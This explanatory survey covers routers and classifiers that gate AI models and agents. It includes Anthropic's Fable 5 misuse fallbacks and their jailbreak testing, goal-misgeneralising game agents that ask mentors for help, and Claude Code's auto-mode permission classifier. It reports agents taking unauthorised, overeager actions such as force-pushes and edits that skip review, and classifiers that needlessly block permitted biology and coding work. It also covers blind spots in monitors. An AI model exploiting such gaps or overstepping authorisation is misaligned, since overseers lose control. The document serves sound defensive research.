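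On AgentDojo, a test of how well agents resist prompt injection, even a perfect router that had to commit to a model before the task began would have prevented at most two points of harm, because one model already failed in only 0.21% of cases. A designer with such a pool doesn't need a router. The result doesn't show how useful a router would be if each model had serious weaknesses that the others lacked. Using one model for everything also has a drawback, since the model with the least harm in the pool of 44 refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

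### Routers that read a model's internal activations

A router could use a richer signal than the text of a query, which may be a poor guide on unfamiliar topics. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) had an openly available language model read each question without answering it, and recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) at the last word of the question. From these, a small network estimated each candidate model's chance of answering correctly. The candidates can be closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the router never needs their activations.

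They tested the router with nine candidate models under two shifts between training and test questions. For the mild shift, they trained it on science and engineering questions from a multiple-choice exam and tested it on humanities and social-science questions from the same exam. For the severe shift, they removed all Humanity's Last Exam questions, which are research-level problems, from the training data and tested the router on 1,225 of them. The table shows the share of questions the chosen model answered correctly, and the difference from a router whose training data included the missing kind of question.

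| Router | Mild shift | Change (points) | Severe shift | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 88.15% | −0.74 | 32.90% | −11.43 |
| Text, graph network | 85.61% | −5.68 | 32.90% | −17.06 |
| Text, nearest neighbours | 85.36% | −0.43 | 23.43% | −6.37 |
| Text, separate predictor per model | 86.53% | −0.40 | 12.82% | −26.20 |

Two of the text-based routers lost less than the 0.74 points that Varshney and colleagues describe as the smallest loss of any router. A small loss isn't always a good sign, because a mediocre router has less accuracy to lose. Final accuracy is more informative, and by that measure routing on activations did best under the mild shift and tied with the graph network under the severe one. It kept a clearer advantage in ranking, with an average AUC of 0.64 on the research-level problems, compared with 0.55 or less for the text-based routers.

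These tests compare routers only with other routers, so they don't show whether 32.90% is better than always using one good model. Torti and colleagues made that comparison by holding out whole families of tasks, such as all the grade-school maths problems, and choosing the fixed model on the remaining families. Their score is the reward minus the penalty for cost, averaged over 13 values of λ.

| Method | RouterBench (7 task families) | SPROUT (6 task families) |
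|---|---|---|
| Best fixed model, chosen on training data | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Nearest neighbours by activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Varshney and colleagues' network, adapted | 0.6949 | 0.7829 |

The nearest-neighbour router that compared queries by meaning did no better than the fixed model, much like the safety router under shift. Torti and colleagues traced the failure to which neighbours the router found. When a family is present in training, about 95% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours belong to it. When that family is removed, most of the neighbours come from a single other family (78% on RouterBench). That family is rarely the one whose records best predict which model will do well, since questions on similar topics can need different models.

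Both routers that used activations beat the fixed model on both benchmarks. One likely reason is that questions with similar activations more often call for the same form of answer, though Torti and colleagues say this doesn't fully explain the gain. They chose which layer of the model to read after exploring RouterBench, so the smaller gains on SPROUT are more reliable evidence. Both benchmarks test accuracy and cost on exam-style tasks, where a wrong choice only lowers the score.

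### The Claude Fable 5 fallback

A router that screens requests for misuse can't be checked against a set of known correct decisions, because the right decision depends on what a person would do with the answer. Anthropic began using such a router widely on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier flags something, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also examine what Fable 5 writes, so they can intervene after an answer has begun, which an ordinary router cannot do.

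At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This measures how often they intervened, not how often they were wrong. Suppose one session in 10,000 involved someone planning serious harm, and 500 of the 10,000 fell back to Opus 4.8. At least 499 of those 500 would come from people who meant no harm, and the rate would be 5% whether or not the classifiers caught the one who did.

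Anthropic made the biology rule broad on purpose. Earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer certain that this was enough, so it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. It described this as a tradeoff for releasing the model sooner. A strict threshold is reasonable when a routing mistake could help someone build a biological weapon. A broad rule is also easier to check than a narrow one. Any biologist can tell whether a question is about biology, but judging whether the answer would help build a weapon takes rarer expertise, and the person asking may be hiding their purpose.

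### Who tested the classifiers

Anthropic relied on people who tried to get past the classifiers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff as testers, who together spent thousands of hours on the work. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. A public bounty programme produced none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. One outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.

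This kind of testing suits an adaptive opponent much better than a random sample of traffic does, because the testers adapt too. It gives an idea of how much effort an attack takes, but a determined group may put in more effort than a few teams did over a few weeks. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower gap. They reported prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

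According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including Opus 4.8, could write the same demonstration. If so, sending those requests to the fallback would have prevented nothing, and the classifiers' mistake gave the user no help that was unavailable elsewhere. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. The company also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extremely strong.

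To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier had been trained to catch that attack, so the figure is a poor guide to how well it would catch a new one. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In the post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, software blogger paddo (2026) recalls that users thought the returning model had become less intelligent. Outside testers took a day to show that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

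### Fewer fallbacks in biology

Over the following weeks Anthropic narrowed the biology rule. Staff rewrote the policy defining what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the revised policy, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

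The 85% is the share of biology requests that used to fall back and that Fable 5 now answers, or 850 of every 1,000. A classifier that was better at recognising harmless questions would produce this result, but so would one that was laxer about all questions. Telling the two apart requires the share of dangerous requests that get through, which the announcement doesn't give. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research.

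Needless withholdings are much easier to count, partly because users complain about them. Anthropic can also measure directly how much they lower performance, since Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Paddo reports that when version 5.1 came out in September, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity classifiers firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's system card for that version, the classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still fire more readily than Opus 5's.

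Complaints are useful evidence only if users know that the arbiter has acted. At first, one category of safeguard made Fable 5 less helpful on requests about developing advanced language models, without any notice to the user. Willison records the outcry that followed. Anthropic then apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has since extended the arrangement to other models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads Opus 5's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second stage, much as the activation-based routers do for accuracy. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback that the user's own words would not. The conversation then stays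 with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false alarm can affect many later answers. For some categories, Anthropic charges for refused requests to make it more expensive to test the classifiers for gaps.

### Misuse by people

This arbiter guards against people who would misuse the model, not against aims the model might have of its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives misuse as the purpose of the safeguards, and the access rules confirm it. Organisations that pass a vetting process can use Mythos, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. Vetting customers makes sense as a protection against misuse, but it would not protect against a model that had harmful goals.

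The classifiers would also miss a model that sabotaged a company's accounts while carrying out an ordinary request to tidy a spreadsheet, because nothing in the request would suggest biology, hacking or distillation. Anthropic examines the model's conduct separately. In automated tests before launch, it found that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and it expected the same of Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. Catching a harmful act during ordinary work would require an arbiter that judges the model's actions, as the classifiers in coding agents do.

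## Game-playing agents that ask an expert for help

An agent that plays a game makes hundreds of moves, and each move changes the situation it faces next, so the arbiter has to decide at every step who is in control. A weak agent moves by default, and the arbiter can call in an expert, which may be a person or a stronger program. Here the expert is both the better player and the trusted fallback, and the weak agent is the one whose reliability is unproven. The arbiter can err by leaving the weak agent in control when it needs help or by calling the expert unnecessarily.

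Timing matters more for game-playing agents than for single predictions. If the arbiter lets an agent walk off a ledge, calling the expert one step later won't help, whereas wrongly letting a classifier label one scan doesn't affect the next scan.

*Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) uses a similar arrangement in robotics. A general-purpose model controls the robot by default, and specialists trained for particular phases of a task can take over, hand back control and take over again later. The conditions for taking over differ from those for handing back, an approach earlier work introduced to reduce switching.

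### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

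This failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under distribution shift but pursues the wrong goal. In training, "move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so the agent could learn either. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but a designer has to know in advance that the coin might move. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses more than 100 training procedures and over 250 unfamiliar environments to study whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training.

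Goal misgeneralisation is hard to catch with an arbiter that looks for signs of doubt, because an agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal may show none. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The weak agent had trained on levels with the coin at the right, and the expert was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins.

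At each step, the weak agent's network gives every possible move a probability. In the simplest version, the arbiter has the expert choose the move for that step if the highest probability is below a threshold. Four other versions use the probability of the move the agent picked, the raw scores behind either probability, or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training. If its highest probability was below 0.40 on 20% of training steps, a threshold of 0.40 would make it ask for help on 20% of those steps. On the new levels, the agent asked almost exactly as often as the training percentile implied. This suggests that it was about as confident where it had the wrong goal as where it had mastered the game. Someone monitoring how often it asked would have had no warning of the shift.

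Asking for help raised the average score above the unaided agent's, even when the agent asked very rarely. The five versions did about equally well. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

Asking at random worked significantly better than any of the five. Suppose a level takes 200 steps, 40 of them near the coin, and the arbiter can ask on 10% of steps. Random asking would give the expert about four moves near the coin, while an arbiter that made all 20 requests at the wall would give it none there.

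Trinh and colleagues also tried a novelty detector, Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and flags those that land far from it. The detector beat the confidence measures when it used the weak agent's internal representation of the game, but it did only about as well as asking at random. Its requests were not correlated with the coin's appearance in the middle of a level.

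### What a better arbiter can and cannot detect

To find out how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues trained two arbiters directly on the levels with moved coins, with the expert available. Designers can rarely do this in practice, because they don't usually have access to the conditions an agent will meet. Both arbiters scored far higher than every other method, and higher than the expert playing alone.

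One arbiter received the game image and asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the weak agent's internal representation, and it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often appeared in the test levels. The score alone would not reveal this shortcut, which would probably fail if the coins moved again.

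Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The agent had never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Reading a model's internal activations helped some of the language-model routers, but it can't help an arbiter detect something the activations don't contain.

### YRC-Bench

CoinRun is only one game, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned the problem into a benchmark with 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The journal version is *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), where YRC stands for "yield and request control".

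At each step, the arbiter receives the state of the game and the weak agent's internal representation, and it chooses who moves. Its reward for the step is

*R* − α*R̄* if the expert moves, and *R* if the agent moves

where *R* is the game's own reward, *R̄* is the expert's average reward per step and α is the price of help, between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, *R̄* is 0.1. At α = 0.5, an arbiter that asks 40 times and gets the coin scores 10 − 40 × 0.05 = 8. Different users would put different prices on an expert's time, so the benchmark combines the results over a range of α.

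The developer must build the arbiter without the expert or the test environment. The expert is absent because experts are expensive and an agent that has mastered its training tasks doesn't need help with them. The test environment is absent because the arbiter is meant to prepare the agent for unfamiliar conditions. The developer therefore has no examples of the situation the arbiter must handle, in which the agent fails and the expert steps in.

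Danesh and colleagues avoid this problem by running a rehearsal on the training tasks. The fully trained agent plays the expert, and a copy with less training plays the weak agent. The developer tries several thresholds and keeps the best. Methods that used the rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

That result probably overstates how well rehearsal works. Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not make the undertrained copy perform enough like the real agent on the test tasks, and rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those. Matching the two also requires knowing how well the real agent does on the test tasks, which a developer may not know before deployment.

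The benchmark covered 23 methods, and none came first in more than three environments. Asking the expert at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, was among the most successful. Simple confidence thresholds significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, in 10 environments. This is weak evidence against novelty detectors in general, since the benchmark tested no other kind and left Deep SVDD's settings at their defaults.

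For comparison, Danesh and colleagues again trained arbiters on the test tasks with the expert present. The ordinary methods came close to these arbiters in only three environments. In one of them, an agent must cross a grid without falling into lava, and its uncertainty was highest near the lava. The gaps were largest on the robot tasks. When the robot had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the best ordinary method scored 0.73, and the worst arbiter trained on the test tasks scored 0.83. On the other four robot tasks, the gap was between about 21% and 40%.

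Danesh and colleagues then looked for the cause. Choosing the threshold on the real test instead of in rehearsal made little difference in most environments. Replacing the simple rules with a neural network trained on the test brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. A threshold on one number therefore seems too crude, even when the developer sets it well.

The arbiter is judged against another trained arbiter rather than by a panel of people. duo-ai's *Skyline*, part of the documentation for a software library on this problem, explains that people can't easily tell when an AI agent needs help, because situations that are hard for the agent may look easy to them. A person watching the game might therefore be a poor judge of whether the arbiter asks for help at the right time. The final score is a better check, but developers can rely on it only where they can replay the task many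 times and losing is acceptable.

### When some mistakes are permanent

In CoinRun, dying and running out of time both score zero, and the next level starts afresh. Outside a game, some errors are irreversible. An agent that learns by trial and error can then face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't find out which is which without risking the bad one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or start again. Another approach is to let the agent ask a mentor.

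*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines an action's payoff as its chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all *T* steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to approach zero as *T* grows.

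The agent needs to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent in situation *x* takes the action the mentor recommended in situation *x*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's own choice in *x* by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′.

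They prove that even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

1. Suppose situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own correct action, and advice about one section is no help with the others.
2. Over a million steps, the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections get no advice, so the agent guesses on about 900,000 steps and gets about 450,000 of them wrong.
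3. With *L* = 1, local generalisation allows an average risk of 0.000025 per wrong action in this construction. The risks add up to 11.25, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The mentor, who knows the correct action in every section, would have been perfectly safe.

The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to come from a known, simpler class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under this assumption, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works roughly as follows.

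1. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent looks through the situations where it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the nearest one is too far away, the agent asks. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.
4. The agent also asks at random now and then, so that the predictions keep improving.

The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how much each one can add to the risk. If there are at most 200 mistakes and each adds at most 0.00001, the total is at most 0.002. The total risk above the mentor's shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. This is much stronger than the usual guarantee for online learning, which limits only the average loss per step.

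The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that seek reward as well as safety, in settings where actions determine which situations come next. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent and mentor only in the situations the agent reaches. Under those definitions, an agent already in Hell would count as performing perfectly, because every action there is equally bad.

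### How often the agent must ask

In the 2025 paper, the number of requests for help grows roughly as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this means an agent taking a million steps would ask on about 3% of them if *n* is 1, 32% if *n* is 5 and 53% if *n* is 10. With ten dimensions, getting down to 3% would take about 10^33 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce requests.

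The guarantee also requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect novelty detector. This can be hard. In CoinRun, two images that differ only in the coin's position are almost identical pixel by pixel, but the right move may be different. An agent that compared pixels would treat the new situation as familiar and wouldn't ask for help. A measure that gave the coin's position enough weight would solve the problem, but the weak agent's internal representation didn't include the coin.

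### The mentor has to be safe

All these results compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee a safe agent only if the mentor is safe. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through a million steps safely, and the theorem guarantees that the agent will do nearly as well. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some high-stakes use, it may be better not to build the system.

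A bad expert can also mislead an agent that learns from it. In simulations in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), an expert that chose at random among the wrong actions did not help the learner, and an adversarial expert made it do worse than it did with no information. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared methods that consult an existing controller while learning continuous-control tasks, and deliberately made the controllers worse. Methods that hand control to the expert during training collapsed when the expert was poorly tuned in deployment. Another method did worse than learning without an expert, even when the expert performed almost as well as the best that learning alone could achieve.

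Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, recognise unfamiliar situations differently. Their agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward of −*L* as possible, where *L* is a large number. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability *q* to receiving −*L* forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*. With *L* = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover.

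Unfamiliar events trigger the handover because the agent considers every possible computable world, including ones where some event leads to disaster the first time it happens. Experience can't rule those worlds out until the event has happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if *L* is large enough, the agent's own policy will never cause a given event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it before. Each extra bit in the shortest such program doubles the *L* that the proof requires. The handover comes before the action, unlike most of the requests in CoinRun.

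The agent also lets mentors take over at random so that it can learn from them. The share of time under mentors provably shrinks towards zero, but this can take a very long time. If the agent values each future step at 99% of the one before, then under the theorem's schedule mentors are still in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the method blocks harmless new actions along with dangerous ones, and that no computer can run it exactly. A practical version would have to replace the ideal calculation with a trained network's estimate of future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their CoinRun agent that estimated future reward had learned to associate reward with a location instead of the coin. A handover rule based on that estimate would probably not have triggered as the agent ran past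 the coin.

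## Classifiers that approve a coding agent's actions

A coding agent can also take irreversible actions, and the expert it would normally ask is the user, who soon tires of answering. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests, and those who didn't want to keep answering them could turn the checks off altogether. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a trained classifier approves or refuses actions in the user's place.

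Here the classifier is the arbiter and the agent is the capable model. If the classifier refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer one, and the user takes over after repeated refusals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature as a research preview for customers on one plan. Auto mode is now the default for people on any plan who use Claude Code in a terminal.

### How auto mode decides

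At launch, each action the agent proposed went through these steps.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every `python` command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
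2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without review. This saves time, and Anthropic reasons that users can inspect the edits later through version control, which records a project's history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and the launch of helper agents.
4. In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word verdict without any reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
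5. If it does, the second stage gives the same model the same material and asks it to reason before deciding. This verdict replaces the first.
6. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

The classifier works from a written policy with more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or interfering with other people's work. Under this policy, the user's own words establish what the agent may do. Anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user agrees to it.

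The last step needs a person at the keyboard, so an agent left running overnight has no human fallback. At launch, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on refusals. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working after reaching the limit, but the refused action still doesn't run.

### What the classifier does not see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, such as the contents of web pages, because an attacker could plant hostile instructions there. A separate detector scans this output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

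Anthropic also tried showing the classifier different parts of the transcript. When it also saw the explanations and the tool output, it became worse at catching actions that went too far, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

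Anthropic has since given some facts back to the classifier. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is being uploaded somewhere public. The agent can't slant these facts because Claude Code collects them itself.

Willison noted at launch that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 regardless of which model was acting. Switching to a stronger agent therefore did not strengthen the classifier. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The choice of model probably matters, since Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful reviewers were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

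### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones (about nine).

Because the sample has only 52 cases, the estimate is rough. If future overeager actions come from the same source, the long-run miss rate is probably between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. If the actions people miss are also harder for the classifier to catch, the true miss rate is higher.

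Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. The table shows what Anthropic's error rates would mean for the first stage alone (8.5% wrongly blocked and 6.6% missed) and for both stages together.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 9,980 | 848 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 20 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

Given the uncertainty, the classifier could miss two to six dangerous actions with both stages. About one in 2,900 approved actions would be dangerous. The classifier would refuse about 57 actions, and about 70% of those refusals would be mistakes, because harmless actions greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

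The second stage avoids about 808 needless refusals and lets through about two more dangerous actions, or one for every 390 refusals avoided. If each needless refusal leads to one retry, the second stage is worthwhile only when the average missed action does less harm than 390 retries. Deleting a branch that a colleague can restore probably does less harm than that, but leaking the company's source code does more. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside the company. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

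### Taking a vague request as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user may ask the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a project. The agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared history, and the classifier accepts the cleanup request as permission. In other cases, it accepted one earlier approval as permission for a similar action later.

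Users sometimes do consent to actions indirectly, so the classifier can't ignore indirect consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to publish a new version of a website doesn't want to approve each command separately. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

According to the current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. One approval normally covers one action. This gives the classifier clearer evidence, but users must know in advance which detail makes the action dangerous.

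### How well people do the same job

Whether a miss rate of 17% is acceptable depends on what the user would do without the classifier. Auto mode is a clear improvement over turning off every check, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse than reading each request carefully.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they read the requests, because if one request in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. To measure users' judgement, researchers need to see how they respond to requests already identified as dangerous.

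Anthropic ran such an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once per session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The table below uses Anthropic's published counts to group the commands by whether the tester refused them and whether auto mode blocked them.

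| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have reduced the share of commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%, so the testers would have added little as an independent check. They also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

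The experiment has several limits. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have cared less than they would at work. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier usually fails when it is unclear what the user agreed to. The comparison leaves out harmless requests, so an arbiter that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic ran the study itself as it prepared to make auto mode the default, although an outside research company recorded the testers' decisions. A gap this large is still good evidence that the classifier beats a person who is clicking through requests, but it doesn't show how the classifier compares with an engineer who is checking commands on a system she knows.

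Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as severe as deleting production data. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall without any gain in safety.

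Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions about people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so knowing the danger doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. The sample wasn't representative, though, and heavy users may simply hear about more incidents.

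Asking people to write rules in advance may not help either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote stopped fewer excessive actions than either manual approval of each action or review by a model. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of what a person wants. That makes past approvals poor ground truth for training an arbiter, because it would learn people's lapses along with their judgement.

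### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose purpose is clear but whose exact scope is not. Its 128 prompts asked an agent to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches, restart services or remove stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds similar jobs the user didn't mean.

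A fixed rule used the ticket, the owner and the part of the system named in the request to determine which targets the user had authorised, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what was risky. Claude Opus compared each action with those answers, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unauthorised actions that went ahead | Authorised actions blocked |
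|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, which skip review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits matter because the project folder contained the records of the jobs and stored files, so changing a record had the same effect as running a command. The agent often edited a record when it couldn't find the command it expected. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool available, not trying to avoid the classifier.

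Gaps in the classifier's coverage explain less than half of the failures. If the classifier had reviewed every file edit and judged each one correctly, 64 of the 142 unauthorised actions (45%) would still have gone ahead. Among the actions it reviewed, it blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so overall a refusal gave no indication of whether the user had authorised the action.

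The mix of tasks accounts for part of that result. In the job-cancellation tasks, auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and only 6 of 57 authorised ones, so it did distinguish between them. In the service-restart tasks, it blocked 13 of 40 authorised actions, but the agent's repeated attempts at the same command inflated that number.

The 81% figure is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together, so their tasks consist almost entirely of the ambiguity that the classifier handles worst. One type of task, removing stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would be 64%. They also tested only one agent, with simulated tools, on the version of auto mode available in April 2026. The agent and the classifier both ran on Sonnet 4.6 at the time, so the same model probably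 both proposed and judged the actions. This could have made the agent's and classifier's mistakes overlap, although the experiment can't show whether it did.

Auto mode gave users a small benefit on these tasks. The agent safely completed 29.7% of them with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks.

### Judging a command by its effects

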